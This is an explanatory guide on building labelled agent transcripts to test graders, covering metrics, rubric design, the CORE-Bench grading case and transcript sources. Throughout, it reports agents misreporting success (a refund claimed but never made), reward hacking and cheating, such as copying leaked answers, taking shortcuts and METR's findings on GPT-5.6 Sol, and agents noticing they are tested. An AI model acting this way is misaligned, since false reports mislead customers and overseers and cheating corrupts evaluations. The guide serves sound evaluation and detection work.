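# Building labelled agent transcripts to test the graders of AI agents

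## What labelled transcripts are for

An AI agent is a language model that does a job by calling tools. It runs commands, searches files, writes to databases, reads the results and picks its next step. Testers want to know whether each run succeeded and whether the agent did anything along the way that it should not have done. They cannot read everything. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single task. So a program or a second language model gives most verdicts, and both make mistakes. A labelled transcript is the record of one run together with a verdict that somebody has good reason to trust. With enough labelled transcripts of good and bad runs, a tester can measure how often the program or the second model is right.

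The basic vocabulary comes from Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task gives the agent something to do and sets out what counts as success. One try at a task is called a trial, and testers usually run several because the same agent can pass one and fail the next. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results, and the model's reasoning where it is visible. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader is whatever scores a trial. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls, so any score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

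Graders come in three kinds. Code graders compare strings, run unit tests or query a database. They are fast and cheap, and anyone can reproduce their verdicts, but they reject valid answers that their writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better result, but failed the task as written. Model graders are language models that read all or part of a run and apply written instructions (a rubric). They can handle free text and questions with many right answers, but they cost more, can give a different verdict when rerun, and need checking against human graders. Human graders are the usual standard for that check, but they are slow, expensive and fallible. Mohl and colleagues warn that their own reviewers may have missed problems in long transcripts full of code.

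### The refund example

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund an order. Anthropic sketches a task like this, in which one check looks up whether the database lists the refund as "processed". Here are three runs of the task.

- **Refund made.** The agent verifies the customer's identity and calls the refund tool, which confirms the payment. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The database holds the refund.
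- **False success.** The refund tool returns an error. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The database holds no refund.
- **Admitted failure.** The refund tool returns the same error. The agent tells the customer that it could not make the refund and passes the case to a member of staff. The database holds no refund.

A code grader that queries the database passes the run with the refund and fails the other two, which is right if the goal is to check whether the customer got the money. A model grader that gets only the closing message can't tell the false success from the real one, because the message is the same in both. If it also gets the tool results, the error is visible, but only a test can show whether the grader catches it.

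The database check gives the false success and the admitted failure the same verdict, but a shop worried about its agent misleading customers needs to tell them apart. The check can also fail the good run by mistake, for example if the payment system writes "pending" for the first hour.

### The CORE-Bench case

Something close to that last mistake happened on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. At its hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. A script compares the answers with reference values. In late 2025 Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the 45 tasks, and within about a week the same model's score was 95%.

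Anthropic lists several causes: a grading script that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a restrictive scaffold. The benchmark team's own account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, makes it possible to separate them, roughly. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, swapped the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, for Anthropic's Claude Code. That took the score from 42% to 78% with the old grading still in place. The team then checked eight tasks by hand, graded them as correct, and dropped a ninth because its dataset had vanished from the web. That gave 95%. Going by the exact percentages on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the steps were 19 of 45 tasks, 35 of 45 and 42 of 44. (35 plus 8 is 43, so either one of the eight or the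 dropped task must already have counted as a pass.)

So the scaffold accounts for about two thirds of the jump, and bad grading alone does not explain it. That split is uncertain because the scaffold changed first and the grading second. In the other order the shares might differ, because an agent that never gets the code to run produces no right answers for the script to reject. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later ran Opus 4.5 on a corrected set of 39 tasks and got 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a gap of 8 points, down from 36 in the earlier comparison. The tasks and the model's reasoning settings differed between the two comparisons, and with 39 tasks the confidence intervals overlap, so this does not settle how much the scaffold contributes. They conclude that the effects of model and scaffold cannot be cleanly separated.

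The numerical grading error is easy to follow. The team had run each task three times by hand, and the script accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval around those results:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is 3, s is the standard deviation of the three results and t is about 4.3, so the interval extends roughly five standard deviations either way. The script was strictest on the most reproducible papers. When a paper's code gives the same number every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, so an agent fails if its answer differs in a late decimal place.

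Some errors also favoured the agents. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with faults such as a wrong reference answer or an over-strict check, and 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer by a shortcut, such as reading it from an existing file. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the original 45 were affected. One task asks for the labels of two lines in a plot, which the agent is supposed to read off after running a long pipeline. Mohl and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting script's code and never ran the pipeline. A grader that checks only the answer cannot detect this. The 95% comes from the set before these tasks were removed, so it may overstate real reproduction, even though the grading errors had made the earlier scores too low.

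Nobody saw these faults sooner because the best agents scored around 20% when the team built the benchmark, and few runs got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. People found the faults by going through individual runs and working out what the verdict should have been. Nadgir and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious transcripts, then manually inspected the flagged tasks and every task graded incorrect, which amounts to building a labelled set after the fact.

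As an easy precaution, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known working output, for each task in advance and confirming that it passes all the graders. These solutions form a labelled set with one positive example per task. The set will expose an impossible task or a badly broken check, but it doesn't test whether the graders also pass runs that they should fail.

### What "positive" means, and the measures

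A positive example is a transcript that has the property the grader is meant to detect, such as success for a success grader or misconduct for a misconduct grader. The false success in the refund example is therefore negative for the database check but positive for a grader that detects false claims. The admitted failure is negative for both. Mohl and colleagues instead call a transcript positive if it reveals a flaw in the benchmark, such as a broken tool or a leaked answer, even if the agent did nothing wrong. These differences matter when comparing published figures, because a false positive from a success grader counts a failed run as a success, while one from a misconduct grader reports misconduct that did not happen.

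Suppose the reference labels (the verdicts that count as correct for the test) mark 100 transcripts as successes and 100 as failures. A success grader passes 90 of the successes and 20 of the failures.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader passes the run | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Grader fails the run | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positive examples that the grader marks positive, 90/100 or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that it marks positive, 20/100 or 0.20. Some papers report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, or 0.80 here. Precision is the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are correct, 90/110 or 0.82. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 170/200 or 0.85.

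If failure counts as the positive class instead, the true positive rate for the same 200 verdicts changes to 0.80, the false positive rate to 0.10 and the precision to 0.89, but the accuracy stays the same.

The base rate is how common the property is in the runs where the grader will be used. Half the runs in the table are successes, but whoever built the set chose that proportion. Precision changes with the base rate, and accuracy can be very misleading when positives are rare. For example, if 1% of runs contain misconduct, a grader that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

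Many graders give a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, say 0 to 100 for how suspicious a run looks, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a run counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more true positives but also produces more false ones. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, measures how well the scores separate positives from negatives without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that the grader scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ordering.

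The table can be used to check the definition of AUROC, with "pass" as the higher of two scores. If one successful and one failed run are drawn at random, only the successful run passes in 72% of draws (0.90 × 0.80), both get the same verdict in 26%, and only the failed run passes in 2%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. This equals the accuracy here because half the runs in the set are successes and half are failures.

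### Four uses of a labelled set

*A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a short guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has users check a grader against known labels before they use its results. The same labels then have several uses.

One use of labelled transcripts is to compare graders. Mohl and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases that human labellers had identified, and Sonnet caught 44%. Only 79 transcripts had human labels for this, but the confidence intervals (80 to 100% and 29 to 64%) do not overlap. Sonnet had a lower false positive rate, 6% against 14%, so which grader is better depends on how serious a missed case is.

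*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by researchers from government institutes, universities and the testing organisation METR, advises setting the threshold by the tolerance for each type of error. Combining two graders involves the same trade-off between missed cases and false positives. When Mohl and colleagues looked for leaked answers, they caught 75% of cases at a false positive rate of 20% by counting a flag from either model, and 39% at a rate of 4% by averaging the two models' severity grades and rounding down. The looser rule might suit a team with people to check every flag, but probably not one that disqualifies runs automatically.

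Labels also let evaluators correct a reported success rate. The grader in the table passes 110 of 200 runs, which gives a success rate of 55%, but the true rate is 50%. Evaluators can estimate the true rate from the reported rate and the grader's two error rates.

The last use is retesting a grader after a change. A model grader depends on its instructions and on the model that applies them. Dubois and colleagues say the whole setup needs validating again when the model changes, because different models can respond differently to the same rubric. The labels can be reused for this, so people don't have to start the slow work of labelling over each time.

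A set of labelled transcripts for testing graders differs from one for training agents. Training data is used to change the agent, and a developer may keep only the good runs for it to imitate. A grader's test set also needs the bad runs, especially those that look like successes, such as the refund that never reached the database. It also has to stay out of training for both the agent and the grader, because a grader that has already seen the labels can score well on them and still do badly on new runs. For the same reason, transcripts used to adjust a grader's instructions by hand should not be used to test it. Mohl and colleagues wrote and revised their grading instructions on one set of transcripts, froze them, and only then tested them on another.

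## Defining the labels and writing the rubric

The refund example needed two labels, one for whether the customer got the money and one for whether the agent told the truth about it. Most tasks need several decisions like this. It's much easier to make them at the start than to relabel transcripts after discovering, two hundred in, that half the labels measure something different from the other half.

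### Choosing the unit

A label can apply to a whole run, to one step, or to a single command. Whole-run labels take the least work to produce, and they are enough for a benchmark that reports one pass or fail per run. With whole-run labels, though, a grader that marks a bad run as failed for the wrong reason can still get full credit.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled agent runs step by step. Their benchmark has 305 tasks for agents that operate a Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard, and each task is split into about nine subgoals, such as inserting a chart into a spreadsheet. The labelled runs average 55 steps, each consisting of a screenshot, the model's reasoning and an action. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the environment allowed that subgoal to be completed, whether the step brought it closer, and whether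 the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took 5 to 20 hours of annotator time per task.

Step labels can be combined into labels for larger units. Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as completed if at least one step completed it, and score the task by its share of completed subgoals. Nobody can recover step labels from a run label. But if the grader also works step by step, combining its flags can make its false positive rate much higher per run than per step. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, independently of one another, and a run counts as bad if any step is flagged. It will then wrongly flag about 42% of innocent 55-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁵).

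Omissions are hard to assign to a step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built a simulated refund desk and made 300 faulty runs by inserting one fault at a time into a smaller number of correct runs. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent stops before doing anything about the refund, and Mohammadi labelled the last step it carried out as the fault. A model grader detected 48 of these 50 faults, but in 34 verdicts it gave a step number beyond the end of the run, which counted as a miss on location. It correctly located all 209 faults that it detected of the other types. Its apparent weakness at locating omissions therefore comes mostly from the convention about which step to label.

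Misconduct often falls naturally into units larger than a step but smaller than a run. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) labelled 456 public agent runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the task. They divided the misconduct into episodes, counting repeated tries by the same route as one episode and independent routes as separate episodes. The 314 runs with reward hacking contained 419 episodes, and 80 of the runs had more than one. If only whole runs were labelled, a grader that noticed one episode in such a run and missed the others would be marked correct on that run.

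### Outcome or path

Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate, so tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order fail good runs.

In one of the faults inserted into Mohammadi's refund desk, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A rule that requires the tools to be called in the prescribed order caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But a script had produced the clean runs, always calling the tools in the same order. When a language model worked the same desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed every other check. Some of the 27 may have deserved the flag, because the other checks can't detect this fault.

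Anthropic does not strictly follow its own advice. Its sketch of a refund task requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. Requiring the identity check seems right because it is part of the job, and paying a refund to an unverified person is a problem even if the database is correct afterwards.

There are also broader arguments for grading the process. Wang and colleagues point out that when a task ends in a finished file, grading only that file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. Capable agents may also reach the right result by illegitimate means. The end state also doesn't show how efficiently the agent worked. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

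Anthropic's objection mostly doesn't apply to Wang and colleagues' subgoals, because they describe intermediate results and let the agent choose its clicks. But the labelling rules only allow a step to target the previous step's subgoal or the one directly after it, so an agent that does things in a different order has no correct label. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by skipping tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another, so their method currently covers only tasks with dependent subgoals.

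Process labels also vary in how well a model can apply them. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no" so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The model is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and the human figure comes from a second person who labelled the same runs independently.

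| Question about the step | Model | Second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Completion is usually visible on the screen, but judging feasibility means predicting what would happen if the agent carried on. For example, a menu option can look absent until someone opens the right submenu. Labellers can reasonably disagree about progress, such as when an edit adds the requested function but also introduces a bug. More reasoning did not help the model judge feasibility. Human labellers marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, whereas the model did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning.

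Mohammadi tested outcome against process more directly. The simulated desk has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm that the order is eligible, refund the authorised amount or pass the case on, and claim nothing in the reply that the records don't support. Like a real payment system, the refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility. To make a faulty run, a program changes one thing in a correct run and replays it, so nobody has to judge where the fault is. Each of the six types of fault has 50 runs. The last column gives the results for a model with 14 billion parameters that saw all the steps and was told to check each one.

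| Inserted fault | Refund or escalation still correct? | Reply changed? | Flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | always | no | 50 |
| Looks up the policy for a product that doesn't exist | always | no | 50 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | if a full refund was due | no | 50 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | never | no | 50 |
| Stops early | never | yes | 48 |
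| Adds an invented promise to the reply | always | yes | 9 |

A grader that checks only the final state of the database would catch 125 of these 300 faults, because the refund or escalation is correct in the other 175. A grader that reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply can't detect the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged. When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw only the request and reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the original runs without the fault just as often, so it was reacting to the kind of case and not to the fault. The step-checking version flagged all 200 and none of the 100 clean runs, though with 100 clean runs the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%.

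The grader needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When it saw the full record but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged these 200 faults at a rate 69 percentage points higher than their clean originals. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. With those step-checking instructions, however, it was bad at reading the reply. It caught one of the four wordings of the invented promises in all 8 attempts, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined.

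These results all come from one simulated desk and small models, with a single clear-cut fault per run. When the model itself drove the agent for 60 runs, 13 failed the automatic checks, all by stopping early. The step-checker caught 6 of the 13 and flagged 4 of the 47 runs that passed. The reply-only grader caught 11 but also flagged 18 of the 47. So the large advantage of step-checking on inserted faults did not carry over to these few real ones.

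A reasonable policy is to label the outcome of every run and add path labels only for requirements that apply regardless of the outcome, such as a mandatory identity check, a forbidden source of answers, or a ban on unsupported claims.

### Attempts, overlaps and "unknown"

Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks disagree about what counts as misconduct. They differ on failed attempts, such as when the refund agent tries to pay out more than the policy allows and the tool refuses. They also differ on minor breaches of the rules, and on runs where the agent abandons a shortcut and then solves the task honestly. So Zheng and colleagues reviewed every run under one specification instead of assuming the benchmarks' labels were correct. For each episode, they recorded where in the run the first attempt and the first successful action occurred. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through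 the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

Whether to label every attempt or only the successful ones depends on what the grader is for. A failed attempt doesn't affect whether a score is valid, so a grader that checks validity can ignore it. But it is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, since whether an attempt succeeds may depend only on the strength of the environment's defences. MALT, a public dataset of agent runs, labels attempts for this reason. Recording "attempted" and "succeeded" in separate fields means the same transcripts can serve both purposes.

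Mutually exclusive labels cause problems when categories overlap. Mohammadi gave every fault exactly one type. The step-checking model found 257 of the 300 faults but assigned the wrong type to 74 of them. In 35 cases where the agent looked up the policy for a nonexistent product, the model labelled the fault a wrong tool call and the reference type was an invented argument, though both descriptions fit. Runs that stopped early received various labels, including "unsupported claim", and some of these were fair too, because the agent had then asserted things it hadn't established. If each property gets its own yes-or-no label, a run can be both a false success and a skipped check, and the grader isn't penalized for identifying the second. If somebody needs a single category, for instance to send each case to one team, the rubric needs a rule for which category takes priority.

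Labellers and graders should both be able to answer "Unknown", but the label needs a narrow meaning. Anthropic suggests letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make something up. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators a "needs review" option for a proposed label, and their automatic system can return "inconclusive", which they define as a limit of the evidence and not a finding about the agent. Missing evidence should be recorded separately from gaps in the criteria, because a missing file has to be supplied, while a gap means the criteria need improving.

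Wang and colleagues have no such option, so the feasibility label defaults to "no" when a step serves none of the subgoals. A "no" can therefore mean either that the software blocked the agent or that the step served no subgoal. Anyone using the feasibility labels has to check the target label as well.

Abstentions also affect the reported results. In a test with 144 runs, described below, Zheng and colleagues' system gave a verdict on 126 and was right on 121. That is 96% of the runs it judged but 84% of all runs. Both numbers are useful, and anyone who reports only the first should at least state how many runs it leaves out.

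### Runs that passed by cheating

When a transcript shows that an agent passed the tests by cheating, evaluators can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or exclude it. If 100 runs consist of 40 honest passes, 10 passes by cheating and 50 plain failures, the success rate is 40%, 50% or 44% (40 out of 90), respectively.

In practice the gap can be far larger. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

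| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all of them come from the same model and the same runs.

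Each rule has a predictable bias. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the agent did the task as set, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out also introduces bias, because cheating doesn't occur at random. Here, leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon, and this is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

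METR's standard rule, which gives a run that passes by cheating a success label of "no", is probably the right default for a test set of labelled transcripts. Under this rule, a code grader that passes such a run has made a false positive error. But the labels should record separately that the run passed the automatic check and that the agent cheated, so that anyone who prefers another rule can recompute the result without rereading the transcripts.

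The label also assumes that the task told the agent what was off limits. METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of the task affect how often a model cheats. Anthropic reports that some of METR's tasks asked the agent to optimise to a stated score, but the grading required a higher one, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. The task description should make clear everything the grader checks, including prohibitions.

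### The evidence behind the label

The person who assigns a reference label may need to see more than the grader will. In one task collected by Zheng and colleagues, one agent worked out its answer from the data it was given and another copied leaked answers, and both got the full reward. The submitted file doesn't show how the agent produced it, so a labeller who saw only the file would give both agents the same label.

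Even the full transcript, which contains what the agent did and what the tools returned, usually omits which files the test program read, where the reported score came from, and whether a change the agent made affected the grading. Zheng and colleagues used only runs that came with the task files, the agent's actions, the official result and the test program's own records. In many episodes, the agent had relied on some property of its workspace that the test program ignored. The annotators could decide how to label these episodes only because they had the reward records and the test program's output.

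They then tested how much such records help an automatic grader. They took 60 tasks in which the task files alone could not show whether an agent had misbehaved, and tried to produce three runs for each. One followed the reference solution, one came from an agent guided towards an honest solution where a shortcut was available, and one replayed the actions of a run that people had labelled as reward hacking. Some runs could not be set up, which left 144. With the environment's records, their system reached the 96% accuracy mentioned above. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the official result reached 36%.

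The 36% score doesn't show how well transcript grading can do at best. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so missing evidence can't fully explain the score. The two systems also differed in more than their evidence, since the full system routes its questions to six specialised model graders and can decline to answer, while the comparison used a single model to give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low score to instability. The test does support the narrower claim that, for some runs, the transcript doesn't contain the answer.

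More records don't settle every case either. In two runs that they describe at length, the log of actions showed only ordinary edits in the agent's own workspace. The label depended on the content of the submitted file and its revision history. No copy of the file survived from one of these runs, so the grader had to rely on the edits recorded in the transcript. Anyone collecting transcripts for labelling should therefore save the final files and the test program's output along with the log.

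It also helps to note, for each positive example, whether the grader will receive the evidence for it. Mohammadi recommends this because the reply-only grader's apparent detections of faults it could not see were not real detections. If the grader never gets the record that decides the label, a miss is little evidence about its judgement, but may be a good reason to give it that record.

### Writing the criteria

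The rubric turns these decisions into questions that a person or a model can answer from the evidence. Anthropic's test for the task as a whole is whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict. Vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts, and much of the disagreement between labellers comes from how the criteria are worded.

A criterion should name something observable. "The agent handled the refund well" is too vague to check, so a better criterion is "The database lists a refund for this order in the authorised amount", which a labeller can look up. In their guidelines, Wang and colleagues define progress as an observable change of state, so an attempted click that does nothing gets a "no".

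Each criterion should also contain a single judgement. If a criterion is "checked the customer's identity and explained the policy", a run in which the agent did only one of the two has no correct label. Wang and colleagues used a language model to split their tasks into subgoals and told it to divide any subgoal with two objectives. Annotators then checked that the subgoals didn't overlap and together covered the whole goal. Anthropic suggests using a separate model grader for each dimension of quality, so that a pleasant tone, for example, can't improve the verdict on accuracy.

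Most of the work in a good rubric goes into borderline cases. The desktop guidelines are worth imitating here because they settle the ones that came up over and over:

- Checking work that is already finished is not progress, unless the check reveals a mistake and changes what the agent does next.
- Closing windows after a subgoal is done still belongs to that subgoal but doesn't complete it a second time.
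- If a required file is missing and the agent makes a substitute, the subgoal remains infeasible unless the substitute is a valid replacement, such as the same original file from another appropriate source.
- If the agent starts over, only the first full completion in the final attempt counts.

The refund rubric needs similar rulings on whether a status of "pending" counts as a refund, whether an identity check counts if it came after the payment, and how to label an agent that promises the money "if the payment goes through". A short example of each, with the correct label and a sentence of explanation, will usually help labellers more than another paragraph of definitions.

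Large rubrics need some structure. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and wrote the rubrics with the papers' own authors. Each rubric is a tree. The root is the replication of the paper, the branches are its main parts, and the leaves are small requirements that a grader can mark as met or unmet. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch counts for 20% of the final score and one of its leaves counts for half of the branch, that leaf counts for 10% of the final score.

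They also tested the grader, which is less common than it should be. People marked a set of replication attempts leaf by leaf, and the team compared model graders with these marks. The grader they adopted, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83. That was an early-2025 model, and the figure isn't comparable with the desktop results above because the material is so different. The design is still useful because every leaf has its own human mark, so readers can see which requirements the grader gets wrong. If only total scores were compared, errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

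### Required and weighted criteria

Anthropic describes three ways to combine criteria: require a weighted sum to reach a threshold, require every criterion to pass, or mix the two. It also recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress but risky when the total score decides between pass and fail.

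Here is a weighted rubric for the refund task, with a pass threshold of 0.6, applied to the three runs from the opening example. We assume the agent checked the customer's identity and consulted the policy in all three.

| Criterion | Weight | Refund made | False success | Admitted failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity checked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Policy consulted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
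| Refund recorded | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation given | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confirmation sent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

The agent that falsely claims success passes, even though it told the customer that their money was on its way when no refund had been made. The honest agent scores 0.1 lower and fails, because it didn't get the credit for sending a refund confirmation.

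Stricter wording removes that advantage. If the criterion reads "confirmation matches the result returned by the refund tool", the false success drops to 0.5 and fails. But a run that satisfies everything except the refund itself gets 0.6 and passes, whatever the wording. In a weighted sum, failing a criterion guarantees an overall fail only if the criterion's weight is greater than one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the refund would need a weight above 0.4, but its weight is exactly 0.4.

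Raising the threshold to 0.7 fixes this problem, but an agent that pays the refund without checking who is asking still scores 0.8 and passes. It's simpler to require both the refund and the identity check, so that a run missing either one fails, and to use the weights for the other criteria. The label for misleading the customer should stay out of the weighted sum, because following the rest of the procedure doesn't make up for misleading someone.

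If a required criterion is badly worded or its check is broken, good runs will fail however well they do on the other criteria. This is a reason to have few required criteria and to try them out on known good runs first.

### Revising the rubric after a pilot

The labels and rubric will probably need revision once people start grading transcripts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade language model outputs and found that the practitioners' criteria changed as they graded. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. The researchers called this change criteria drift. Their study was small and dealt with single outputs, not long agent runs.

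More recent work on agents has run into something similar. When Zheng and colleagues classified the conditions that had made each episode of reward hacking possible, 43% fitted none of their categories. About a fifth of the notes on these unclassified cases described one recurring pattern, which the researchers reported as a candidate for a new category. Early transcripts therefore get labels under a scheme that later transcripts show to be incomplete. The same practical problem arises when a person changes their mind, though the two situations aren't quite the same.

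A labelling team should expect to revise its criteria, so it should start with a small pilot batch that includes some awkward runs. It should then collect the cases where people hesitated or disagreed, rewrite the criteria, and label the batch again under the new version. If the criteria change later, the team should recheck every label the change could affect, which is easier if each label records the rubric version used. Mohl and colleagues froze their grading instructions before the final test, and the criteria behind the reference labels should be frozen by then too. Otherwise the team may be tempted to settle each new disagreement in the grader's favour, which would raise the agreement rate without improving the grader.

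## Finding examples in real agent runs

Once a team has its criteria, it needs transcripts to apply them to. A natural example is an unedited transcript in which the agent showed the behaviour without being told to. Natural examples are the closest available match to the transcripts a grader will assess in use. However, they are rare, and every search method finds some kinds more easily than others.

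### Sources of transcripts

A team's own evaluation runs are the most convenient source, because the team has the task, the scoring code and the official result, and can still save the final files. But agents sometimes notice that they are being tested. MALT, the public dataset of agent runs that METR released in October 2025, has five natural runs labelled for this, all by Claude Sonnet 4.

Using published collections saves the cost of running agents. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, draws on four collections of donated coding sessions (DataClaw, Pi, Hyperswitch and SWE-chat). But anything public may end up in models' training data. Partly for this reason, METR published only the MALT runs whose tasks were already public, 7,179 out of 10,919.

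In sessions with real users, agents do work that somebody wanted done. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 of these sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, which logs coding sessions and stores them alongside the code. No test program scores these sessions, so a labeller has to rely on the transcript, the code and the user's reaction. Users corrected the agent or complained in about 46% of turns, so an objection on its own is weak evidence of misconduct.

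Some of the worst sessions are probably missing. If a user abandons the agent's work completely, the log never reaches the public repository. A model grader rated the sessions' success at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and would have scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. About 16% of the sessions also come from Entire.io's own repository.

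Privacy processing can also remove the evidence for a label. Before releasing the data, Baumann and colleagues run one program that deletes names, email addresses and phone numbers from user prompts and agent responses, and another that deletes credentials such as API keys. They don't collect images. In the refund example, a labeller judging the identity check might compare the customer's name with the name on the order, which is impossible once both names are deleted. In one SWE-chat session, an agent reports a successful fix and the user replies that the feature is still broken, attaching a screenshot that isn't in the dataset. A team with access to the original records can label them before deleting anything, then mark the runs that have lost the deciding evidence.

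### Ways of searching

Reading a random sample of runs gives an unbiased estimate of how common a behaviour is, but it takes a lot of reading if the behaviour is rare. If 2% of runs contain misconduct, a team has to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and about 2,500 to collect 50. Most teams therefore search the runs first and then read what they find.

One clue to cheating is an anomalous score, such as a runtime too short for the computation the program should do. This clue is absent on pass-or-fail tasks, where a pass by cheating looks like any other pass. Looking for odd scores also finds more successful cheating attempts than failed ones, since a failed attempt usually leaves an ordinary low score. Runs with low scores are worth reading too, but the scores often have other explanations. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success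 ratings, one of the two most common problems was that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent could produce anything useful.

Keyword searches take little compute and can cover every run. METR searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "patch". However, "patch" is also common in ordinary software work, and an agent that breaks a rule without commenting on it may use none of these words.

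A language model can screen every transcript and pass the suspicious ones to people. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,574 coding sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected, with quotations as evidence. People read 100 of these records and found two recurring errors. The model flagged behaviour as inappropriate when the developer hadn't complained, and it attributed problems to the agent when the explanation was in files missing from the log. So the researchers had the model check each claim against its quotations in a second pass, which kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two people then read 200 of the remaining episodes and, after discussing their disagreements, judged 93% genuine.

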